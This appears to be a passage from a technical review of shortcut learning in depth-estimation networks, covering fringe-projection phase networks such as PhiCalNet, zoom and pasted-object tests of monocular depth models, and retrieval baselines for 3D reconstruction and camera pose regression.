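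The closest published relative of signal sensitivity comes from Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*. They cropped photographs and enlarged the crops to full size, as a phone's digital zoom does. Nothing in the scene has moved, so the depth of each remaining point should stay the same. If a zoom by a factor s multiplies the predicted depth by s^(−α), the correct exponent is α = 0, and a model that judges distance purely by apparent size has α = 1. On 800 photographs, the smallest version of Depth Anything V2 had a median α of 0.95, which means that a threefold zoom brought the scene to about 35% of its original predicted distance. Downsampling and re-enlarging a photograph, which loses as much detail as a twofold zoom but keeps the same view, changed the predicted depth by only 1.3%. (AI agents wrote and ran the experiment code with limited direction, and Noor and Arifin say they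 checked it.)

Across 32 combinations of model and data set, the size of α had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the extra error from a threefold zoom, but only −0.09 with the error on normal photographs, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal a large α. The same α could also have different causes. Depth Pro, which estimates the camera's focal length as well as depth, had α = 0.31, but supplying the true focal length changed this to −0.03. Its error therefore came from its focal-length estimate rather than from how it processed the scene. For fringe networks, a low S would likewise show that the stripes have little influence on the output, but not which part of the network loses them.

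A model that always predicted the same depth would pass the zoom test, because zooming shouldn't change the prediction. It would fail the stripe-patch test, where the prediction should change. Together, the two tests would check that a model responds to relevant changes in the input and ignores irrelevant ones.

Noor and Arifin also used the zoom test for training, fine-tuning the small Depth Anything V2 model to predict the same depths for zoomed and unzoomed versions of a photograph. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, α fell from 1.03 to 0.18. But blurring a photograph without zooming now changed the predicted depth by 29.6%, compared with 1.1% before, because enlarging a crop blurs it and the model had learned to treat blur as a sign of zoom. Training it to ignore blur as well reduced the change from blurring to 4.9% and α to 0.05, but raised the error on normal KITTI photographs by about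 a quarter. A fringe network trained on patched images could similarly learn to detect the edges of the patches, so its score on further patched images would no longer show that it follows the phase.

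## Making the network output phase instead of depth

Haroon and colleagues changed what the network outputs instead of retraining it on a diagnostic test. Their redesign, PhiCalNet (July 2026), predicts the phase of the stripes, and a fixed calculation converts it to depth. They argue that this removes the shortcut, because a network that doesn't output a surface can't fill an outline with a familiar shape. PhiCalNet's object MAE was 4.46 mm, compared with 14.54 mm for the best depth-regressing U-Net. But PhiCalNet also received the true fringe order at every pixel, which no version of the depth network did.

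### From stripes to depth in four steps

PhiCalNet starts with the same 31-million-parameter U-Net but gives it two output channels. For each pixel, the U-Net outputs two numbers, s and c, which should be proportional to the sine and cosine of the wrapped phase. Suppose it outputs s = 1.04 and c = 0.60 for one pixel.

The second step divides both numbers by √(s² + c²), which puts the pair on the unit circle at (0.87, 0.50). A two-argument arctangent then gives the phase, 60 degrees. The third step adds a full turn for each stripe. With k = 14, the absolute phase is 14 × 360 + 60 = 5,100 degrees. Finally, the calibration layer converts this phase to projector row 510, as in the first worked example, and triangulates the depth.

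Training adjusts only the U-Net. The other steps are fixed but differentiable, so an error in the final depth can still be backpropagated to the U-Net's parameters. Predicting a sine and cosine is also easier for the network than predicting the wrapped phase directly, because they vary smoothly at the end of every stripe, where the phase jumps from 180 to −180 degrees.

Haroon and colleagues get the fringe order from the benchmark's Gray-code images. They decode seven of these for each view, smooth the result with a median filter, and add it after the U-Net has finished. The U-Net takes only one striped image as input, but an instrument that worked this way would need eight images per view.

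### Training on angles

The training loss has three parts:

L = L_angle + 0.5 L_gradient + 0.1 L_depth.

The angular term is a weighted average, over the object's pixels, of

min(|Δφ|, 2π − |Δφ|),

where Δφ is the difference between the predicted and true phase. This measures the shorter way round the circle, so a prediction of −179 degrees for a true phase of 179 counts as an error of 2 degrees and not 358. The weight rises from 1 in the middle of a stripe to 4 at its ends. The gradient term compares how s and c change between neighbouring pixels with how they should change. The depth term is the hybrid absolute error that worked best for the depth network.

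Haroon and colleagues retrained PhiCalNet with each term removed in turn. The last column gives the share of object pixels with an error above 100 mm.

| Loss | Object MAE (mm) | Object RMSE (mm) | Errors above 100 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 4.46 | 17.82 | 0.103% |
| No angular term | 6.03 | 25.17 | 0.238% |
| No gradient term | 4.71 | 18.20 | 0.103% |
| No depth term | 4.27 | 16.41 | 0.081% |

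The angular term matters most. Removing the depth term improved every result, which Haroon and colleagues attribute to an accurate phase already implying an accurate depth. They still kept the depth term because later versions could use it to adjust the calibration during training.

This result weakens the paper's claim that the key design choice is combining a phase output with a differentiable calibration layer. Without the depth term, the calibration layer plays no part in training, and PhiCalNet becomes an ordinary phase-predicting network followed by the classical conversion to depth. That version had the lowest error, although the 0.19 mm gap may be noise, since the paper gives one result per setting.

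The most useful variant, PhiCalNet trained on the depth term alone, is missing. It would have the same loss as the depth network, so it would show how much of the improvement comes from supervising the phase directly.

### Why the RMSE hardly changed

The average error fell by a factor of 3.3, but the root-mean-square error (RMSE) fell only from 17.88 to 17.82 mm. Squaring gives large errors much more weight. If one pixel in a thousand is off by 500 mm and all the others are perfect, the mean error is 0.5 mm but the RMSE is 15.8 mm.

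PhiCalNet's errors look much like that. Half of the 2,002,360 object pixels in the test set are within 1.79 mm of the correct depth, and 90% are within 8.92 mm, but 2,060 pixels (0.103%) are off by more than 100 mm. Removing those pixels reduces the RMSE over all pixels from 20.28 to 6.46 mm. These large errors also make the results uneven between objects. The average error was 1.63 mm on one view of the bottle and 13.18 mm on one view of the drill, about the same as the depth network's 12.21 mm on its drill image.

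Haroon and colleagues trace the large errors to the ends of the stripes. If a pixel in stripe 14 has a true phase of 179 degrees and the U-Net's output corresponds to −179 degrees, the output is off by only 2 degrees, but adding 14 full turns gives 4,861 degrees instead of 5,219. This puts the pixel almost a whole fringe period away from the correct depth. In the drill's error map, such pixels form stripes along the lines where the phase wraps.

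They call this a structural limit of single-image measurement, on the grounds that a continuous network cannot follow a discontinuous phase. But the U-Net's actual targets, the sine and cosine, are continuous. The jump appears only in the arctangent, and it does damage only because the order was fixed beforehand. *Generalized Fringe-to-Phase Framework for Single-Shot 3D Reconstruction* describes a way round this. Its network also predicts a rough absolute phase Φ′, and the order comes from

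k = round((Φ′ − φ)/2π).

If φ slips from 179 to −179 degrees, k goes up from 14 to 15, and the total is 5,221 degrees, which is off by 2 degrees. The rough phase only has to be accurate to within about half a turn, so most of these errors seem avoidable without taking another image.

Haroon and colleagues also gave PhiCalNet three images, with the stripes shifted by 120 degrees between images. The object MAE fell to 1.16 mm, the RMSE to 7.24 mm, and the share of errors above 100 mm to 0.011%. They interpret this as confirmation that a single image lacks the necessary information. Three shifts are also the minimum for the classical formula, which gives the phase at each pixel without a network. They don't report the formula's error with the same true fringe order, so it isn't clear that the network adds anything once there are three images.

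### How much depth does one stripe span?

The explanation for the large errors is inconsistent with their size. With the correct fringe order, a wrong phase can move a pixel by at most one fringe period, which Haroon and colleagues put at 50 to 100 mm. Yet 1,059 pixels, just over half of those in the tail, are off by more than 500 mm and account for 86% of the total squared error. An arctangent never returns a phase more than one turn away from the truth, so it can't produce the "multi-wrap excursions" to which the paper attributes the most extreme values.

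Either the supplied order was wrong at those pixels, or one period spans much more than 100 mm of depth. The dimensions of the virtual instrument suggest the second. From the focal length and aperture that Haroon and colleagues list for the camera, it sees an area about 0.55 m high at a distance of 1.8 m. If the pattern's 31 or so stripes cover that height, each is about 18 mm wide. Moving a surface by ΔZ shifts the stripes across it by roughly bΔZ/Z, and the projector sits b = 0.1 m below the camera, so a shift of one stripe takes

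18 mm × 1.8/0.1 ≈ 320 mm.

A period of 75 mm would require stripes about 4 mm wide and a pattern only 13 cm high, which would leave most of the background unlit.

A test with deliberately wrong fringe orders supports the same conclusion. Haroon and colleagues raised or lowered the order by one at randomly selected object pixels. PhiCalNet's error rose from 4.46 to 4.56 mm with 5% of pixels changed, and to 6.75 mm with 25% changed. Replacing the order at 25% of pixels with a random number from 0 to 31 gave an error of 8.67 mm. They conclude that a source of fringe order that is 95% accurate would be good enough, and that true fringe order is therefore "a convenient formalism" rather than a strict requirement.

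These increases are much too small. If a wrong order costs at least 50 mm, errors at 25% of pixels should add about 12 mm or more to the average, and they added 2.29 mm. The median filter probably explains the difference. It replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which is very good at removing isolated errors. If the researchers corrupted the order before filtering it, most of the errors never reached the network. Real decoding mistakes tend to cluster, for example along the edges of stripes, and a median filter would leave many of them in place. (Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that scattered errors are milder than clustered ones.)

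The errors that got through were large. For the three-image version, changing 25% of the orders by one raised the average error by 2.21 mm and the mean squared error by about 1,900 mm². If a small number of pixels caused both increases, dividing the second by the first gives the size of each pixel's error, about 860 mm. The estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over views, but errors of 50 to 100 mm could not produce a ratio that large.

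Haroon and colleagues say that three-shift and 18-shift phases differ by about 8 degrees here. At 50 mm per period, that is 1.1 mm, close to their three-image result, which supports the smaller period. The calibration files would show which period is correct. A period of several hundred millimetres would make the phase predictions look much better, since an error of 4.46 mm is 21 degrees of a 75 mm period but only 5 degrees of a 320 mm one. The 6 mm spread on the flat plane would be about 7 degrees of the 320 mm period. Only about two fringe orders would fit between 1.5 and 2.1 m at any pixel, so the ambiguity in this benchmark would be much milder than the theory section of the diagnosis paper implies.

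### Physics as a penalty

To find out whether the architecture was responsible for the improvement, Haroon and colleagues tried the obvious alternative. They kept depth as the network's output and added a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_hybrid + λ × mean|P(D̂) − Φ|,

where D̂ is the predicted depth, P the calibration run backwards from depth to phase, and Φ the true absolute phase. Methods that add physical laws to the loss in this way are known as physics-informed neural networks.

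Adding a penalty didn't help. Penalty weights of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 gave errors of 16.44, 14.87, 16.50 and 17.05 mm, all worse than the 14.54 mm without a penalty. Haroon and colleagues argue that a penalty leaves the shortcut available because it depends only on the output. A network that recognises a bottle and fills in a nearly correct surface gets a small penalty whether or not it has used the stripes, and it can reduce the penalty further by filling in the surface more accurately.

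That argument is sound, but this particular penalty was never likely to do more. At any given pixel, the true depth determines the true phase, so the penalty is roughly

(2π/W) × |D̂ − D|,

where W is the depth of one period. This is the depth error again in different units, and the main loss already penalises the depth error. The striped image does not appear in the formula at all. The comparison therefore shows that counting the depth error twice doesn't improve the network, which is a weaker result than showing that physics in the loss cannot work.

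A more informative penalty would use the predicted depth to calculate the stripes the camera should have recorded, and compare them with the actual image. It would miss an error of a whole period, since a surface displaced by that much produces the same stripes. But it would penalize a template that was wrong by a quarter of a period, so training would push the network to use the stripes.

### Is the architecture the cause?

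PhiCalNet differs from the depth network in more than its output. It trains on phase labels, and its main loss ignores the background, which the depth network has to set to zero. It also receives the fringe order, which neither the original baseline nor the versions with a penalty received. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of the fringe order from the effect of predicting phase.

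The researchers also used true depths to help the depth network, rescaling its output with each object's nearest and farthest depth before scoring. This took two numbers per view, whereas PhiCalNet received an integer for each of about 67,000 object pixels.

As on the flat plane, a network given the true fringe order could ignore the image, always predict a phase of zero, and still put every point in the middle of the correct period. If the true depths were spread evenly across the period, the average error would be W/4, which is 12.5 to 25 mm for the stated period of 50 to 100 mm. The depth network's error of 14.54 mm lies within that range, so on these figures the fringe order alone could match it. PhiCalNet's error of 4.46 mm is well below the range, which shows that it gets phase from the stripes, but some of its advantage over the depth network would come from the order.

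With a period of 320 mm, the same calculation gives 80 mm. PhiCalNet would then have reduced the error left by the order by a factor of 18, and nearly all of its accuracy would come from the phase. So if the published period is a mistake, it makes the redesign look less successful than it was. Even a reduction by a factor of 18 would not show that a depth network given the same order would do worse.

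The direct test is to give the depth network the fringe order as a second input channel and score both networks on depth in millimetres. However, the order changes at the pixels where the phase wraps, so the boundaries in the order map are contour lines of known phase. A network could interpolate between them and recover a smooth surface quite accurately without using the striped image. PhiCalNet can't do this, because the order enters only after the U-Net. As a control, training a third network on the order map alone would show how accurate such interpolation can be.

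When Haroon and colleagues trained versions of PhiCalNet to predict the order as well as the phase, instead of giving them the true order, the average error rose to at least 596 mm. PhiCalNet therefore needs the true order to produce accurate depth maps, but this error doesn't measure how well a phase network without it recovers relief.

The claim that a phase output removes the shortcut "from the hypothesis space" is not strictly true. The calibration converts any depth map into a phase map, so the U-Net could still recognise a drill and output the sines and cosines for a typical drill surface. The phase output does change which rule is easier to learn. The cosine of the phase is close to the input image, whereas computing it from a typical surface would require the surface's position to within a small fraction of a period. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, a phase target makes the stripes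 a much more available feature. That is a good reason to expect phase networks to use the stripes, but it does not rule out the shortcut, so the redesigned network still needs the same tests as the old one.

### Disagreement between snapshots

Haroon and colleagues also compared how well each network's errors can be predicted from its uncertainty. They saved five copies of each network at different points late in training, ran all five on every test image, and used the standard deviation of the five depths at each pixel as the measure of uncertainty. Discarding the 5% of object pixels with the highest uncertainty reduced PhiCalNet's RMSE by 64%, from 20.6 to 7.4 mm, and the depth network's by 3.5%, from 28.4 to 27.4 mm.

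They see this as independent confirmation of the diagnosis, because PhiCalNet fails where the physics is ambiguous, while the depth network's errors are spread out and shared by all its copies. But the size of the difference depends largely on how the errors are distributed. A thousandth of PhiCalNet's pixels cause most of its RMSE, so any method that finds and removes them will reduce it greatly. If the depth network's errors followed a Gaussian distribution, even a perfect detector that removed the worst 5% would cut the RMSE by only 13%.

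PhiCalNet's bad pixels are also unusually easy to find. Near the end of a stripe, a tiny difference between two copies can put their phases on opposite sides of the jump, so their depths differ by a whole period. Flagging every pixel whose predicted phase is within 9 degrees of the jump would also discard about 5% of pixels, and it would probably catch many of the same ones without five copies.

The depth network did better on the other measures. The rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.41 for the depth network and 0.30 for PhiCalNet. The researchers also turned the disagreement into error intervals using conformal prediction, which finds the multiple of the standard deviation that covers, say, 95% of the validation errors and applies it to new images. On the test set, the intervals that should have contained 95% of true depths contained 97.7% for the depth network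 and 91% for PhiCalNet. But the depth network's intervals were 297 mm wide on average, half the benchmark's range of distances, and PhiCalNet's were 25 mm.

The method assumes that validation and test pixels are interchangeable. Each set has only five objects, and neighbouring pixels tend to share the same error, so millions of pixels amount to far fewer independent cases. Haroon and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason for PhiCalNet's shortfall. More fundamentally, the test measures where errors occur, not which cue caused them. Five copies of a network that read the stripes with the same bias would agree as closely as five copies that shared a template.

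### Other networks that output phase

Networks that output phase predate PhiCalNet. *Fringe pattern analysis using deep learning* (2018), by Feng and colleagues, trained a network to predict the sine and cosine terms of the phase from one real fringe image. They used the resulting phase to measure the radii of two spheres, both about 25.4 mm, with errors of 17 and 21 micrometres. These errors aren't comparable with an object MAE, because fitting a sphere averages out the error at individual points. They still show that a single image of a smooth surface contains accurate phase information.

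A network can also output the images that the classical method needs. *Dynamic 3-D measurement based on fringe-to-fringe transformation using deep learning* (2019) describes a network that turns one fringe image into a set of phase-shifted images, and a version that turns one or two fringe images into sets with different stripe widths, from which the classical method can get the fringe order. Generating the shifted images is reasonable because the input contains the phase. To generate wider stripes from a single narrow pattern, however, the network must supply the missing fringe order, so a shape prior can return at that stage. *Single-Shot 3D Reconstruction via Nonlinear Fringe Transformation* (2024) divides the field into direct methods, which output depth, and indirect methods, which output an intermediate result.

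*Generalized Fringe-to-Phase Framework for Single-Shot 3D Reconstruction*, which presents one of these indirect methods, provides the best evidence that the choice of output matters. It compares six networks on real images of sculptures and laboratory tools. Each phase network also learns to predict the rough absolute phase that determines the fringe order, so none is given the true fringe order. The table lists the root-mean-square errors, which the paper reports without a unit.

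| Input image | Network output | RMS error |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Phase-shifted images | 0.385 |
| Stripes | Sine and cosine terms | 0.392 |
| Stripes | Wrapped phase | 0.610 |
| Stripes | Depth | 0.916 |
| Random speckle | Depth | 0.923 |
| Plain white light | Depth | 1.104 |

The last row, where the object is lit with plain white light and the network has no stripes to use, is the control missing from the work on PhiCalNet. Adding stripes reduces the error of a depth network by 17%. Training the network to output phase-shifted images instead of depth, with the same striped input, reduces the error by a further 58%. The stripes therefore contain a lot of information that the depth network fails to use, which is what a shape-prior shortcut would look like on a real instrument. The table also supports the use of sine and cosine in PhiCalNet, since predicting the wrapped phase directly,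 including its jumps, gives a noticeably higher error.

This comparison is also limited, because the phase networks have an additional output and additional labels. They may also learn the fringe order from the typical layout of the scenes, so their accuracy could fall on unfamiliar scenes. But no network in the table receives a true fringe order, so access to one can't explain the gap, though it might for PhiCalNet.

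*Physics-informed deep learning for fringe pattern analysis* (Yin, Che and colleagues, 2024) builds the physics in at an earlier stage. It starts from a classical single-image method that separates an image into spatial frequencies, keeps those near the frequency of the stripes, and reads the phase from what remains. The method's filters become trainable parts of a network, initialised at their classical settings, and a small second network refines the result. This restricts the network more than PhiCalNet does, because the initial phase has to come from frequencies near that of the stripes. The classical method blurs sharp edges, where the stripe frequencies overlap with those of the background, so the second network has to correct the phase there and could bring in priors when it does. Yin and colleagues trained on 800 real images and report that the network generalises well to unseen objects.

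Neither approach gives the network the information it needs to identify each stripe. Qian and colleagues got that information from a second camera. The alternative is to encode it in the projected pattern, as researchers did before deep learning by adding several stripe patterns together. *Single-Shot Multi-Frequency 3D Shape Measurement for Discontinuous Surface Object* (2023) explains that a network might help because the usual way of separating the patterns causes large phase errors around discontinuities and isolated surfaces.

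Kong, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Single-Shot Composite Fringe Projection Profilometry with Pixel-Wise Uncertainty Quantification*, provide a recent example. They combine coarse, medium and fine stripes in one pattern. The brightness of each set varies from top to bottom. To keep the sets distinguishable, they multiply each one by stripes of a different width that run at right angles to it, so that their brightness varies from left to right. A U-Net, trained separately for each set, outputs the sine and cosine of its phase. The coarsest set has a single period across the whole projector, so its phase has no ambiguity, and the finer orders follow one after another from

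k_i = round((f_i/f_(i−1)) × Φ_(i−1)/2π − φ_i/2π),

where f_i is the number of stripes in set i. The rounding also protects against the errors that make up PhiCalNet's tail, because the order adjusts when the predicted phase slips across a jump. If each set has eight times as many stripes as the one before, the coarser phase has to be accurate to about 22 degrees.

All three patterns share the projector's brightness range, so each has less contrast, and Kong and colleagues warn that steep surfaces and imperfect equipment can mix the patterns together. They also measure uncertainty by having each network estimate the noise at every pixel and combining these estimates with the disagreement between snapshots. In their experiments on still and moving scenes, this uncertainty correlated well with the actual errors.

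A network may not use the fringe order even when the image includes it. The coarsest phase depends mainly on a pixel's position in the image and only slightly on its depth, so a network could estimate it from position and the usual distance of objects. The composite pattern makes this easy to check, because a researcher could shift the coarse stripes without moving the other two sets and see whether the predicted coarse phase shifts by the same amount.

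## Monocular depth, 3D reconstruction and camera pose

An ordinary photograph, taken without a projected pattern, contains no direct measurement of depth. If everything in a scene were twice as large and twice as far away, the photograph would look the same. A network that estimates depth from one photograph (monocular depth estimation) therefore has to rely on some regularity in its training scenes, such as the usual height of a car or the flatness of roads. Relying on such a prior would be a shortcut for a network that could measure depth from sharp projected stripes, but it is not one here. The important questions are which regularity the network relies on and when that regularity fails.

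Four papers from 2019 investigated shortcuts in networks that estimate depth, 3D models of objects and camera position. The networks they tested are long out of date, but the controls they introduced are still useful.

### Where the car meets the road

There are two simple ways to judge the distance of a car in a photograph. If the car's real height is H and it is h pixels tall in the image, then

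Z = fH/h,

where f is the focal length in pixels. The other way uses the point where the car touches the road. If the road is flat, the camera is at height Y above it, and the contact point is y pixels below the horizon, then

Z = fY/y.

If a camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and is 1.6 m above the road, an object that touches the road 56 pixels below the horizon is 20 m away (700 × 1.6 / 56). This formula has the same form as the stereo formula, with the camera's height in place of the distance between two cameras. It triangulates distance by assuming the road is flat, and it works for objects of any size.

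In real photographs, a car's position in the image and its apparent size indicate the same distance. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) separated these cues by cutting cars out of images from KITTI, a driving dataset, and pasting them into other KITTI images. They simulated distances from one to three times the original by changing the car's position and size together, its position alone, or its size alone. They tested four convolutional networks, including MonoDepth. When both cues changed, three of the networks tracked the distance well and the fourth overestimated it. When only the position changed, the estimates still roughly followed the distance, though MonoDepth's became more scattered. When only the size changed, none of the networks' estimates changed, even when the car shrank to a third of its original size.

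The networks weren't necessarily wrong to rely on vertical position where one might have expected them to use size. A shrunken car whose wheels touch the same point on the road could be a very small car at the same distance, as the flat-road formula implies. The test therefore shows only which cue dominates when the two conflict. The extra scatter in MonoDepth's estimates suggests that size also had some influence.

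The flat-road rule fails when the camera tilts, unless the network detects that the horizon has moved. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated tilts of 2 to 3 degrees by cropping the images up to 30 pixels higher or lower. MonoDepth's estimate of the horizon moved by only 71% of the true shift, so the network partly relied on the usual camera angle. In the example above, a tilt that moved the horizon by 10 pixels would leave 2.9 pixels uncorrected. Depending on the direction of the tilt, the car at 20 m would then seem to be at 19 or 21 m, and a car at 60 m would seem to be at 52 or 71 m. Van Dijk and de Croon suspect that the networks use the vertical position of objects in the image instead of their distance below the horizon, in which case the errors would be larger.

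MonoDepth also did something close to filling in an outline. When the researchers removed the middle of a pasted car, the depth map hardly changed, and the bottom and side edges alone produced an almost complete car. But when they pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the depth map showed flat road instead. Adding a dark shadow underneath made both objects appear. In a test on 60 backgrounds, a black strip at least 13 pixels thick gave a distance within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object, while a white strip did not work.

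Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, so a dark strip was a reliable sign of an obstacle in the training data. Relying on that strip is a shortcut, because a fridge standing on the road is plainly visible even without a shadow, and its distance can be estimated from where it touches the road.

Van Dijk and de Croon could not say whether this behaviour came from the lack of variety in KITTI or from convolution, which handles shifted patterns better than resized ones. A 2023 follow-up, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated their tests on DPT-Hybrid, a transformer network built around self-attention. DPT-Hybrid still relied on the contact point, but less than MonoDepth did, and size now improved its estimates but was still not enough on its own. It also coped better with tilts and detected the fridge without a shadow. As the follow-up points out,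 DPT-Hybrid had been trained on a larger collection of images from many different cameras, so the cause remains unclear. DPT-Hybrid is also a poor test of whether convolution matters because it first uses a convolutional network to extract features from the image.

Among newer models, the smallest version of Depth Anything V2 behaved in Noor and Arifin's zoom test almost as if it judged distance by apparent size alone. But zooming also moves the contact point away from the horizon by the same factor, so a model that used only the contact point would behave the same way. The result shows that the model mostly fails to account for the change in focal length, but it doesn't show which cue the model uses. Repeating the pasted-car test would help separate the cues. Computer-generated scenes like those in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*,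 which vary the objects and the camera separately, could also supply the true distances that the pasted cars lack.

### Which pixels are enough

Instead of changing the objects in a photograph, Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that a depth network needs. They trained a second network to produce a mask M for each image I, with values between 0 and 1, by minimising

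difference(N(I), N(I × M)) + λ × mean(M),

where N is the frozen depth network. The first term keeps the depth map close to the original, and the second penalises every pixel that the mask keeps. Raising λ makes the mask sparser.

One network's root-mean-square error on indoor photographs was 0.555 m with the whole image, 0.617 m with 75% of the pixels, 0.758 m with 36% and 0.882 m with 22%. The 36% setting, which Hu and colleagues chose for their analysis, raises the error by 37%, so they are generous in describing the accuracy from sparse pixels as similar to that from the whole image.

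The masks kept many edges, but not always the strongest ones. On a road, they kept a guard rail but dropped the white line. Indoors, they kept the faint border between a cabinet and the wall but dropped a stronger edge at the bottom of the cabinet. As a control, the researchers used an ordinary edge map as the mask, and the depth estimates became less accurate, so edges in general were not enough to replace the image. The useful pixels included edges that show the layout of a room or road, the insides of small objects, and the area around the vanishing point.

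Hu and colleagues suggest that the networks recognise small objects and use their size to judge distance. This seems to conflict with the pasted-car results, although those involved different networks. They also suggest that the networks may focus on vanishing points because distant points tend to produce large absolute errors, so the training loss gives them more weight.

A pixel that the mask drops may still affect the depth estimate when the full image is available. If two cues provide the same information, the penalty encourages the mask to keep only one. The mask can also add information, because the network that produces it receives the whole photograph. The outline of the masked area could convey a shape. Applying the same mask to a uniformly coloured image would reveal this, since any variation in the estimated depth would have to come from the mask or the network's defaults.

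This method could directly test whether the fringe U-Net takes the shortcut. If the predicted relief barely changed when a mask kept only the object's outline, the network would need very little information from the stripes inside that outline.

### Looking up a similar shape

Some networks go beyond depth and produce a complete 3D model of an object from one picture, including the back. In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019) asked whether such networks infer the shape from the picture or just recognise the object and retrieve a similar shape. They tested three leading networks (AtlasNet, OGN and Matryoshka Networks) on all 55 categories of ShapeNet, a library of 3D models.

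They compared the networks with two methods that can only recognise objects. The clustering method sorts the training shapes into 500 groups, uses an image classifier to pick a group, and outputs the group's average shape. The retrieval method picks the training shape that best matches the picture and outputs it unchanged. They scored the results by intersection over union (IoU), the volume shared by the predicted and true shapes divided by the volume they cover together.

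Retrieval had the highest mean and median scores and was the best method in 30 of the 55 categories. Even clustering beat AtlasNet and OGN. Tatarchenko and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly perform recognition. The scores show that recognition is enough to match the networks' accuracy, but not that the networks rely on it.

Their statistical evidence for a common method is weak. For most categories, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found no significant difference between the score distributions of the networks and those of the recognition methods. This doesn't show that there is no difference, and the test probably had little power. The published p-values are those of a test on two samples of 50 values each, whatever the category's size, so the test seems to have compared the heights of the 50 bars in each histogram instead of the scores themselves. It would be more informative to check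 whether the networks and the retrieval method fail on the same objects, and whether a network's output is closer to the retrieved shape than to the true one.

The retrieval method scored highest, but no method reconstructed most objects well. Half of the retrieval method's predictions had an IoU below 0.43, and Tatarchenko and colleagues show that even two shapes with an IoU of 0.59 can differ greatly.

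Changing the coordinate system shows more clearly what the networks do. In the usual set-up, all the chairs in the output face the same way, so a network can produce a typical chair without working out how the one in the picture is turned. When the output had to match the camera's view, retrieval lost much more accuracy than OGN and Matryoshka Networks, partly because each view of an object now counted as a separate shape, which made retrieval harder.

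In this set-up, they also measured how much of the surface each method reconstructed to within 1% of the width of the reconstructed volume. For cabinets, Matryoshka Networks scored 0.33 and retrieval 0.23. The closest training shape, chosen using the correct answer, scored 0.27. A network that beats the closest training shape is probably doing more than looking it up. (The researchers chose the closest shape by IoU, so another training shape might have scored higher on this measure.)

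With the usual coordinates, the closest training shape beat every method, which means ShapeNet's test objects often have near-duplicates in the training set. Retrieval is less competitive when the input already contains 3D information. *Detail Preserved Point Cloud Completion via Separated Feature Aggregation* (2020) applied a similar control to networks that complete partial 3D scans. Retrieval averaged 0.44, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for two existing networks.

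The fringe benchmark could use the same control. For each test view, a program could find the training view with the most similar outline and output that view's depth map, rescaled. If the error were near the U-Net's 14.54 mm, the network's accuracy would be unremarkable. A much higher error would show that the network does more than copy stored surfaces, but the network could still be blending several of them without using the stripes. With only 40 training objects, retrieval may also do badly because nothing in the training set resembles a power drill.

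### Looking up a similar viewpoint

A network that seems able to locate a camera may also be relying on retrieval. In absolute pose regression, a network trained on photographs of one place predicts the position and orientation of the camera that took a new photograph there. The established alternative matches points in the photograph to a 3D map of the place and calculates the camera's pose from those matches.

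Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, start from the last layer of such a network, which computes

pose = b + α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₙpₙ.

The vectors b and p₁ to pₙ are fixed after training, and only the weights α depend on the photograph. If every training photograph was taken from a point on the same straight line, the network can fit them with b on the line and the position part of every p parallel to it. The network will then predict a position on that line for any photograph.

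To test this, the researchers trained two networks, PoseNet and MapNet, on photographs taken while riding up an escalator, then tested them on photographs taken while riding down the neighbouring one. Both networks placed the test photographs on or near the line of the first escalator, while Active Search, which uses a 3D map, handled the change. PoseNet's fixed vectors did not all lie along that line, so it could have produced positions elsewhere, but its weights never combined the vectors correctly. As with the fringe U-Net, training may not find the right answer even when the network can represent it.

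Sattler and colleagues used DenseVLAD as the retrieval control. It uses hand-designed features to find the most similar training photograph and returns that photograph's camera pose. A variant interpolates between the poses of several similar photographs. The table gives median position errors in metres for three outdoor scenes in Cambridge.

| Method | Type | King's College | Shop Facade | Street |
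|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoseNet (learned loss weights) | Regression | 0.99 | 1.05 | 20.7 |
| MapNet | Regression | 1.07 | 1.49 | – |
| AnchorNet | Regression from training views | 0.57 | 0.52 | 7.86 |
| DenseVLAD | Retrieval | 2.80 | 1.11 | 5.16 |
| DenseVLAD with interpolation | Retrieval | 1.48 | 0.90 | 15.4 |
| Active Search | 3D map | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| DSAC++ | Predicted 3D points | 0.18 | 0.06 | – |

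No regression method beat retrieval consistently across the scenes, and on the largest one, Street, plain retrieval beat even AnchorNet. The networks appear to have relied at least partly on similarity to known views rather than on geometry. But several beat retrieval at King's College, so they were not just returning the pose of the most similar photograph.

An experiment with more data supports this mixed interpretation. The researchers built a 3D model of the Shop Facade scene and rendered extra training views from it. Increasing the training set from 203 to 9,412 images reduced MapNet's position error from 1.07 to 0.33 m and its orientation error from 4.70 to 1.46 degrees. Retrieval with interpolation, using the same 9,412 images, had errors of 0.38 m and 6.41 degrees, so retrieval could explain MapNet's position error but not its much lower orientation error. Active Search, a geometric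 method, had errors of only 0.01 m and 0.04 degrees using just the original 203 images.

DSAC++ is the most relevant method for the redesign of the fringe network. It predicts the 3D position of the point shown at each pixel, then calculates the camera pose geometrically. PhiCalNet likewise predicts an intermediate quantity and calculates the final result from it. On Shop Facade, DSAC++ had slightly more than a ninth of AnchorNet's error and less than a tenth of the error of every other pose-regression network in the table. These results come from real photographs and involve no oracle input, so they independently support having a network predict an intermediate quantity. They don't isolate the effect of that choice, because the methods differ in other ways. *Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression* (2021) notes that methods of this kind fail to converge on larger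 scenes.

### Paintings, screens and mirrors

Some depth models developed since 2019, such as Depth Anything V2, train on huge, varied collections of images, so they are less likely to depend on the shadows or camera angle of one data set. Visual illusions test the more general prior that an image region resembling a 3D scene usually is one.

Some illusions cannot be resolved from the image alone. A photograph showing only the inside of a painted hole could look identical to one of a real hole, and no method could distinguish them. A wrong depth estimate counts as a model error only when the rest of the image reveals the flat surface, for example through a picture frame or the surrounding road.

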